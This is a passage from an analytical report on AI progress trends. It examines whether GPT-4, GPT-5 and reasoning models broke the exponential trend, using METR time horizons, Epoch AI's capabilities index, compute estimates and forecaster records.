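Alexander proposes expecting, by default, that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current trend from 2019, which gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. But his rule counts from the last change in the trend, and Epoch AI's index sped up in April 2024, about two years before he wrote. Counting from then raises the chance to 50%. The rule is therefore as sensitive to the starting date as METR's doubling times are.

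Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. They were right that nobody could rule out a plateau from the data available in February. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and in its abstract they also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

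### Stating the forecast before the release

The best protection against forking paths is to write down a forecast before the result exists. On 14 January 2026, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of at least 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. A month later, after Opus 4.6 came out, the newsletter called this forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Because the first forecast was public, readers can see the mistake and how large the correction was.

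The forecast will be hard to score because METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was using at the time, so it could not have confirmed a reading of 24 or 100 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that used the 80% horizon instead. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel to predict the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

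The panel's median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, implies a doubling time of about seven months. That is close to METR's pace since 2019, the longest baseline. The pace since 2023 would have given nearly 6 hours, and the pace since 2024 about 11. The same experts gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Even at a doubling every seven months, Mythos Preview's score would reach eight hours in early 2027, so they must have expected a sharp slowdown.

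The survey was a good but imperfect test of expectations. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey opened, and anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen METR's result. A stricter forecast would close before the model is announced and specify the task suite, the harness and how cheating is treated. Sol's score shows that the treatment of cheating can matter more than the model.

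### Checks for a model that is already out

Analysts who did not make a forecast in time can still report every reasonable specification, as METR did for Opus 4.6. Four of the six results in the table of leads show the model ahead of schedule, so the finding depends on the baseline and the tasks. This doesn't imply a two-thirds chance that the model was ahead, because the six results share most of their data and aren't equally plausible.

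Running the same calculation on earlier releases also shows how large a lead an ordinary model can have. Here it is for successive record-holders in METR's January table and for Opus 4.6, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

| Model | Compared with | Days between releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 81 days early |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 113 | 5 days late |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | 109 | 33 days late |
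| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 90 days early |

Opus 4.6 had the largest lead, but o3's was almost as large, and the two record-holders between them were on or behind schedule. If all four were ordinary releases, the last would have the largest lead one time in four. The size of the lead also depends on which earlier model it is measured from. In METR's later figures, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has about half of Opus 4.6's horizon. Measured from GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 was about 75 days early, a smaller lead than o3's.

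The analyst can also hold out the latest models when fitting the curve. METR's March note held out groups of tasks instead, which tests how well a curve describes one model's results but not how well it predicts the trend. Ge and colleagues could have used Claude Opus 4.5 as a first test of their S-curve, since METR had published the model's score seven weeks before the date on their paper.

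## Whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 broke the trend

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people called GPT-4 a leap and GPT-5 a disappointment. Measured against their trend lines, the two releases differ much less than those reactions suggest. GPT-4 was probably a few months ahead of its line, and GPT-5 was close to its own.

### GPT-4's training compute

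Epoch AI, in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, estimates that OpenAI used 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 2.8 years later. That is a 67-fold increase, or about 4.5-fold a year. GPT-4 is therefore on the trend, since Epoch AI's published growth rate for the largest training runs is 4 to 5 times a year. GPT-4 came three months earlier than fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would predict, and two months later than fivefold growth would.

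This check is partly circular because Epoch AI's data run to May 2024, so GPT-4 helped to set the growth rate. Epoch AI therefore repeated it with data from before GPT-3's release. Compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for frontier models, defined here as the ten largest training runs to date. Extending these rates from GPT-3 gives about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4's compute falls between these figures, but the range is too wide to rule out a threefold jump in either direction.

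GPT-4 falls below the trend if the baseline includes only language models. The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5 times a year between 2017 and 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times GPT-4's figure, which would make GPT-4 11 months late. This is a poor baseline for GPT-4, because language models started small and were catching up with the rest of AI in their first years. Epoch AI finds that growth among the ten largest slowed to about five times a year around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release.

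If the true figure for GPT-4 is half or twice Epoch AI's estimate, its place on the trend moves by five or six months.

### GPT-4's benchmark scores

OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from small training runs, but benchmark scores can be surprising even when the loss is predictable. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with other companies' general models and with the best published results, many of which relied on extra training or methods designed for one benchmark.

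| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best general model from another company | Best result with special methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% | 75.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0% | 48.1% | 26.2% | 65.8% |
| ARC (school science) | 96.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |

In programming, GPT-4 raised the record by only 1.2 points, because GPT-3.5 combined with a method called CodeT had already reached 65.8%. The gain looks much larger when GPT-4 is compared with Google's PaLM, which scored 26.2%. On MMLU, GPT-4 raised the record by 11 points.

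The result on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, also depends on how the models answered. *ChatGLM* (2024), a paper on the GLM family of models, reports a score of 52.9% for the first version of GPT-4, just above the record of 50.3% that Google's Minerva had set nine months earlier. Minerva's score came from a majority vote over many attempts at each problem, which added almost 17 points. If GPT-4's score comes from single attempts, which is the usual practice, its lead over Minerva without voting was nearly 20 points.

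MMLU has the best historical data for a trend test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021 and its Chinchilla 67.5% in March 2022, and Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that October. After a correction for guessing, the log-odds are −1.09 for GPT-3, 0.27 for Chinchilla and 1.51 for GPT-4. The top score's log-odds rose by 0.81 a year between GPT-3 and Chinchilla. At that rate, GPT-4's gain of 1.24 over Chinchilla would have taken about 18 months. GPT-4 came a little under a year after Chinchilla, seven months ahead of the trend.

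| Past rate taken from | Previous record | Scale | GPT-4's arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to Chinchilla | Chinchilla | Log-odds | 7 months early |
| GPT-3 to Flan-PaLM | Flan-PaLM | Log-odds | 7 months early |
| Gopher to Chinchilla | Chinchilla | Log-odds | On time |
| 1.2 points a month | Chinchilla | Percentage points | 4 months early |

The third row is the weakest because its rate comes from two DeepMind models released less than four months apart. Steinhardt (2022) worked out the last row's rate by hand in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, eight months before GPT-4's release.

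### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, wanted forecasts he could later score. In 2021 he paid forecasters on a platform called Hypermind to predict the best results on MMLU, MATH and two other benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. He published a review every summer.

The forecasts were wrong in the first year, well before GPT-4. Planned Obsolescence reports that forecasters expected records of 57% on MMLU and about 13% on MATH by June 2022. Chinchilla reached 68% on MMLU, and Minerva reached 50% on MATH. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, and had not expected the record to pass 50% until 2025. Minerva's score was therefore the largest break with forecasts on either benchmark. Google achieved it by training an existing model on technical text, letting it write out its working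 and taking a majority vote among its answers.

Steinhardt concluded that people who underestimate progress should practise, and in July 2022 he registered forecasts of his own for June 2023.

| Benchmark | Hypermind's median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | Record on 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% (GPT-4) |
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% (a fine-tuned GPT-4) |

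GPT-4 beat Hypermind's MMLU forecast by 14 points but Steinhardt's by only four, and Flan-PaLM had already passed Hypermind's forecast in October. Steinhardt's review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), puts GPT-4's result at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so he had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

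His reasoning was close to a trend test. He assumed that progress would continue at three-quarters of the earlier rate of 1.2 points a month, which gives 10.8 points over the year. He added this to 74.2%, the score he calculated for a hypothetical model with Chinchilla's general knowledge and Minerva's skill at science, and got 85%. He then lowered his forecast a little because he estimated only 79% from his list of possible improvements, and because there was some chance that nobody would publish a record-setting language model. He expected most of the gain to come from larger and better-trained models, and afterwards judged that it had, since OpenAI's model got its score without writing out its working or looking anything up.

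The MATH record is weaker evidence about GPT-4 because it came from a later OpenAI project that fine-tuned the model on mathematics. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's size, data and the balance between them added 11 points over Minerva, training it to write solutions step by step added 8, and using less mathematical text subtracted 1, which makes up the 18-point gain. The original GPT-4's score of 52.9% would have been below the 10th percentile of his forecast, which was 55%.

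Hypermind's miss on MMLU may have had more to do with its forecasters than with GPT-4. A participant commenting on Steinhardt's review thought the traders there were less informed, and recalled that the site displayed current scores, which could have pulled their guesses down. This participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result for "many months before the public".

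### The argument over GPT-4

Ajeya Cotra, writing with Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence, argued that ChatGPT and GPT-4 took experts by surprise. Machine learning researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022 expected AI to need years to write an essay for a high school history class or answer easily searchable questions, but the new models could do both within months. Cotra also cited private conversations with researchers who had used the free ChatGPT and were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning.

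This is good evidence of surprise, but much of it concerns ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The survey also records what people expected, and few of them had fitted a trend. Cotra reports that researchers' predictions on the two benchmarks for which she had advance forecasts had improved by the time GPT-4 came out.

Others point to what people could do with GPT-4. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as a proof of concept, whereas companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. A model can pass a threshold of usefulness even if the underlying trend is steady, just as aircraft range could increase steadily until a plane was able to cross the Atlantic.

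GPT-4's long lead is harder to dismiss as evidence of a break. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a finding by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months, and the median lead since GPT-4 has been about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's lead, scored barely higher, so if Opus was on the trend line, GPT-4 had been almost a year ahead of the trend.

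It is also possible that Claude 3 Opus was below the line, and a long lead depends on how fast rivals move as well as how good the leader is. The index isn't enough to settle this, because GPT-4's margin of error is wide and its baseline is weak. The series starts in December 2021, and nearly all of that baseline comes from before 2023, a period for which Epoch AI advises caution with any estimate.

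On the other side, the compute estimates put GPT-4 on schedule, and Steinhardt's forecast came within a few points. METR's time horizons also support a smooth trend. Epoch AI's *GPT capabilities progress* reports that GPT-4's 50% horizon was 36 times GPT-3's. That is 5.2 doublings in 1,020 days, or one every 197 days, close to METR's long-run figure of 196. This match is limited evidence, because METR fitted its line to a series that contains both models and very few others from before 2023.

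So few models have scores on the same benchmarks that analysts have to estimate past rates of improvement from two or three data points. Between GPT-3 and the summer of 2022, only two models, both from DeepMind, set an MMLU record without fine-tuning, and the MATH record rose in one very large step.

It is also uncertain which date to use for GPT-4. OpenAI had finished training the model months before releasing it, and the participant who stayed out of the MMLU question already knew GPT-4's score while others were still making their forecasts. If GPT-4 is dated five months earlier, its lead on MMLU grows from seven months to a year. But DeepMind and Google also took time to publish, so GPT-4's lead should grow only if OpenAI's delay was longer than theirs, and only by the difference. Nobody outside the companies has the dates needed to calculate it.

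The evidence best supports a level jump of a few months on general knowledge, though it could be anywhere from zero to a year depending on the baseline. None of the measures supports a jump of several years.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), a magazine article published the week GPT-5 came out, described an industry that had gone from giant leaps to incremental gains. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found the model roughly level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science. GPT-5 did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and its gain on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was in line with the trend.

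Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from the choice of baseline. In *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a self-described non-technical writer recalls expecting the model to feel like as big a jump as GPT-4 was from GPT-3. The writer concluded that GPT-5 was not a big step up, but that this didn't mean progress had stalled.

Epoch AI found that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was similar to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. The later gain was smaller but took less time. It amounts to 4.6 doublings in 877 days, or one every 189 days, slightly faster than the pace up to GPT-4.

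GPT-5's time horizon on METR's newer task suite is about 60 times GPT-4's, a difference of 5.9 doublings. GPT-5 arrived nine months early relative to the long-run pace of 196 days per doubling, but more than three months late relative to the 131 days that METR measured on the new suite for models since 2023. GPT-5 is thus near the trend, and whether it is ahead or behind depends on the suite and the starting year.

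Epoch AI's comparison of ordinary benchmarks is looser. Most tests on which GPT-3 scored above the floor had saturated by 2025. OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini 99% on HumanEval. Epoch AI therefore used one set of well-known tests for GPT-3 to GPT-4 and another for GPT-4 to GPT-5, choosing tests on which the older model had scored poorly. It found large gains in both periods, but choosing tests this way makes such gains likely. It also compared scores in raw percentage points, which it acknowledges are an imperfect measure.

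The chart has another flaw, which probably makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was. For some tests, Epoch AI could not find a score for the original GPT-4, so it used later versions. On Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it used GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. *ChatGLM* reports that this model scored 73.4% on the MATH benchmark, 20 points above the original GPT-4.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasts for the year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the record reached 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was the only one they underestimated by as much as 20 points. These results cover the whole year and other models contributed to them, but they give no sign that 2025 fell short of what informed people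 had expected.

### Less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier.

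GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending the industry trend of four- to fivefold growth a year from GPT-4 to August 2025 gives between 6 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, it was at least nine months behind that trend. The largest runs at other companies were closer to it; Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

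A model can be on trend by date and off trend by compute because its score depends on two inputs. One is the compute, *C*. The other is how much the developer's methods get out of each operation, *A*. Their product is often called effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*.

A trend line over dates includes the usual growth in both compute and methods. In its study of training runs, Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. Suppose the other third came from methods, and that compute grows 4.5 times a year. Over the 2.4 years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a typical model on the trend would compare with a model that had only GPT-4.5's compute as follows.

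| Increase since GPT-4 | Typical model on the trend | Model with GPT-4.5's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (*C*) | 37 times | 10 times |
| Methods (*A*) | 6 times | 22 times |
| Effective compute (*E*) | About 220 times | About 220 times |

Both models are at the same point on a chart of scores against dates. On a chart of scores against compute, the second model is far above the curve because its methods improved almost four times as much as usual.

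Epoch AI thinks that better methods did this for GPT-5. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. The techniques behind reasoning models, from around September 2024, made later training productive enough that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's rough example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, instead of $200 million and $2 million.

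Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too long. The techniques need many experiments, which take longer on a large model, and training data that OpenAI would have had to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside the company, and the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Epoch AI also notes that training compute is hard to define when a larger model may have written some of a smaller one's training data.

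GPT-4.5 is the opposite case to GPT-5. It kept up with the compute trend but apparently trailed a rival at coding, the skill customers cared about. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a curve of scores against compute to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which came out over eight months and so probably used similar methods. Extended from GPT-4 to ten times its compute, the curve matched GPT-4.5's scores or fell slightly below them. But Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI as believing that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

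### The models in between

Before GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-4.1, among others. Each contributed part of a gain that would otherwise have appeared all at once. *ChatGLM* reports MATH scores that show this pattern even among versions of GPT-4.

| Version | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% | 52.9% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 84.7% | 64.3% | 83.7% |
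| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 86.7% | 73.4% | 88.2% |

In 13 months, with no change in the model's version number, scores rose by 20 points on MATH and 21 on HumanEval. The MMLU score hardly changed, probably because the test was close to saturation.

The same thing happened with time horizons. GPT-5's horizon was about 25 times GPT-4's, a gain that five successive improvements of 1.9 times would produce without any one of them looking like a leap. On METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-5's horizon was less than twice that of o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore saw a much larger gain than someone who had been using o3, but GPT-5 was about on trend in both comparisons.

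The name GPT-5 also covers more than one model. The newsletter issue *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5* explains that GPT-5 consists of a fast model, which improves on GPT-4o, and a reasoning model more like o3, and that the system chooses between them for each request. A user whose question went to the fast model was not using the model that got the highest benchmark scores.

Which model got the name GPT-5 was partly a matter of timing. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at one. If OpenAI had called it GPT-5, the official step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have come a little over five months earlier, with ten times the compute and a smaller gain on coding.

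## Whether reasoning models broke the trend

o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first public models trained with the methods that let GPT-5 score so well with less compute than GPT-4.5. Progress on the main indices has been faster since about then. Analysts disagree about when the speedup began and how much of it reasoning models caused.

### The bend in the capabilities index

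Epoch AI dates the change in the ECI trend to 8 April 2024. It scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, kept the 17 that set a record, and fitted a line with one bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The same method gives a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The break test by Ho and colleagues also gave April 2024.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
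|---|---|---|
| Pace before the bend (ECI points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the bend (ECI points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The bent line has a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single straight line (lower is better). Epoch AI also used the Akaike information criterion, a similar score with a lighter penalty for extra parameters, and reported an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. That penalty is too light for 17 points, and the usual correction for small samples cuts the ratio to about 4. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. Epoch AI did not test the bend against smooth exponential growth.

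Scores from 2026 are a harder test because none of them went into the fit. Refitting the 17 records reproduces Epoch AI's slopes. For 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the single line predicts a score of 156.9 and the bent line predicts 162.9. The model scored 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). That score comes from a later edition of the index, but both editions give Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, so the scales should be close. The faster pace had therefore lasted for more than two years, and a run of lucky scores in 2024 would not explain that.

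### Eight curves on four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI asked which kind of curve best predicts scores it has not seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built with item response theory from several contests and benchmarks, including FrontierMath
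- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code

Epoch AI prepared four versions of each dataset. The first included only models that set a record on release, and the second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third gave the best score available each day, so the line stayed flat between records, and the fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next. The fourth version matters most for a claim about pace, because a company that splits the same progress into more releases can otherwise appear to speed up.

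It fitted eight curves to each version.

| Curve | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest, with a jump allowed |
| Line with an optional bend | Constant, or one change if BIC favours it |
| Log-augmented line | Rises slowly, with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
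| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Heads towards infinity at a finite date |

Epoch AI first fitted the curves to ECI scores up to June 2024. It measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later scores, added one more model to the fit, and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit, which is long enough to count as forecasting and short enough to leave several test periods.

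Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on a few scores. It ranked the curves again after dropping each model in turn or, for the daily series, each block of a tenth of the days. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI describes this method as approximate, and it doesn't produce a p-value.

On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023, however it prepared the data. The two separate lines did best overall, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump and improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth rate.

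The two lines had an advantage over the other curves because someone had already sorted the models into two groups. There were no reasoning models in June 2024, so nobody could have drawn the second line then. The result shows that the distinction describes the record well in hindsight, but not that a forecaster could have used it.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of work. But the benchmark has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

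Epoch AI also cautions against generalising from the other three measures, which consist largely of programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and a program can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### The timing problem

If reasoning models caused the change, the bend should come no earlier than 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. The best estimate of the bend's date is five months before that release, and the 90% interval ends more than three weeks before it.

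Some models without built-in reasoning were also improving at the faster pace. On METR's older task suite, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes that June, and an updated version reached 29.6 minutes in October, ahead of o1-preview's 22.2. The ratios between these horizons exaggerate the gain, because most of it falls in the 2-to-30-minute range that Nguyen and Fithian found nearly flat. But the ECI, which doesn't use human times, shows the same pattern. In Epoch AI's September 2026 update, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus and 11 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5.

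GPT-4 may explain part of that contrast. If it was well ahead of its trend line, the slow year was a return to trend and the old pace was faster than it looks. Over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, non-reasoning records rose by about 6 points a year.

The method of dating the bend also explains part of the problem. Epoch AI's bent line can't show a jump. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, the best-fitting bend will come before September, because the steeper half must start rising sooner to reach the new level. The September 2026 update shows how large this effect can be. It fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning records, with slopes of about 14 and 6 points a year. The reasoning line is 4.7 points higher on 12 September 2024. The two lines meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before any reasoning model came out.

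The original 17 records can instead be fitted with two lines, split at o1-preview's release, that need not meet. The slope is 8.3 points a year before the release and 13.5 after, with a jump of 4.7 points between the lines. This fit and the one with a bend in April both use four parameters, and their residual sums of squares are 133 and 138. Their BIC scores are less than one point apart, so the data do not favour either one. Extended to June 2026, the later line predicts 161.1, which is also well within the interval for Claude Fable 5.

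One of the early points on the fast line probably has the wrong date. The table used for the April 2024 result lists Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 with a score of 132.3, the highest before o1-mini. The 2026 table lists a May version that scored 127.2 and a September version that scored 132.7, which suggests the 132.3 score belongs to the September version. Removing that point moves the best-fitting bend later by only a few weeks but raises the estimated jump at o1-preview's release to about 5.6 points.

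The timing is therefore compatible with reasoning models having caused much of the change, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise still needs another explanation.

### Four explanations

Epoch AI points out that within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write out long reasoning, and users and testers spent more compute on each answer. Better training data and training aimed at popular benchmarks could also explain any break in the trend. These possible causes would produce different patterns.

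| Explanation | When the pace should change | Where gains should be largest | Gain if answers stay the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | When companies increased it, perhaps before o1-preview | Tasks that a program can check | Yes |
| More compute per answer | With o1-preview | Problems with many steps | Little or none |
| Better training data | Gradually, in all kinds of model | Fields where the data improved | Yes |
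| Benchmark targeting | When the targeting began | Well-known benchmarks | Possibly |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the first and third explanations best, because it improved without long chains of reasoning. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used on it. Some of the progress on the non-reasoning line may also come from reasoning models, through training data. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that DeepSeek-V3, which counts as a non-reasoning model, was trained partly on the outputs of an early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

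The WeirdML results suggest that more compute per answer isn't the whole explanation. If longer thinking were enough, reasoning models should have gained on WeirdML too. This evidence is weak because there is little early data.

Benchmark targeting alone can't explain such widespread gains. Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks it had. Scores showed essentially no improvement on only about 10% of them and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. They barely improved on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Both are harder to train on than mathematics, as the first explanation predicts. But reasoning models also did notably better on one test involving images, and o1 beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended answers.

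This comparison may overstate how broad the gains are, because benchmarks mostly contain questions with definite answers, the kind that suits reinforcement learning.

More reinforcement learning is the best single explanation, because it accounts for the emphasis on checkable tasks and is consistent with a break that began before o1-preview. It also made longer answers useful, so the first two explanations overlap.

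### What reasoning training is worth in compute

Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute a company would have needed to get the same scores without reasoning. They call this the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute.
2. Find the score of a reasoning model, such as o1, whose likely base model is in that family.
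3. Read off the curve how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach that score.
4. Divide that figure by the base model's compute.

Suppose the base model scores 50% and the reasoning model scores 77%, a rise of 1.2 in log-odds. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 to the log-odds, the gain is equivalent to using 10 times as much compute. If it adds only 0.8, the gain is equivalent to 32 times as much, and if it adds 2.4, about 3 times. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the slope of log-odds against compute, which comes from a handful of models.

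On GPQA, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9 times. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for competition mathematics, other OpenAI models, and the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most results were between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. They think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

The figures used earlier to compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 imply that effective compute grows about ninefold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about one year of progress. The full range runs from no jump to about two years. A jump of 4.7 points on the ECI equals seven to nine months at the older pace. The smaller figure on the index is expected, because Ho and Berg used mathematics and science benchmarks, where reasoning helps most.

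The paper lists several reasons for caution. Test questions may have leaked into training data. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which base model each reasoning model came from, and o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Better pretraining methods also raised the scores of newer ordinary models, which makes the S-curve too steep and the estimated gain too small.

### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

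Ho and Berg estimated that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To separate the two, they looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. Even then, it wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer answers.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used the same data and corrected for this. He plotted the newer model's score against the length of its answers and read off what it would score at the older model's length. The difference between that and the older model's score is the gain from better answers, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

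| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's correction is sound, and on this evidence most of the first generation's gain came from longer answers. His straight lines can't hold near 0% or 100%, but he reports that using an S-curve doesn't change the conclusion. The result rests on one pair of models and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had improved the base model too, the gain from reasoning training at equal length would be even smaller. The training still matters, because it taught the model to use answers up to 30 times as long.

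On the hardest MATH problems, generating 30 times as much text added 28 points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase. If this pattern holds, steady gains require exponentially longer answers, and the faster pace will last only while people are willing to pay for them. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly, so more of the coming progress will have to come from compute used to generate answers. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* also predicts that gains from reasoning will level off.

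Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that the cost per task can rise either because the tasks are larger or because the model costs more relative to a person doing the same work. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5. If a better model does a ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times as much compute but still costs 5% of what the person would. If the ten-hour task costs $500, the share rises to 50%, and only a little more progress of that kind is affordable. Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they don't show which kind occurred.

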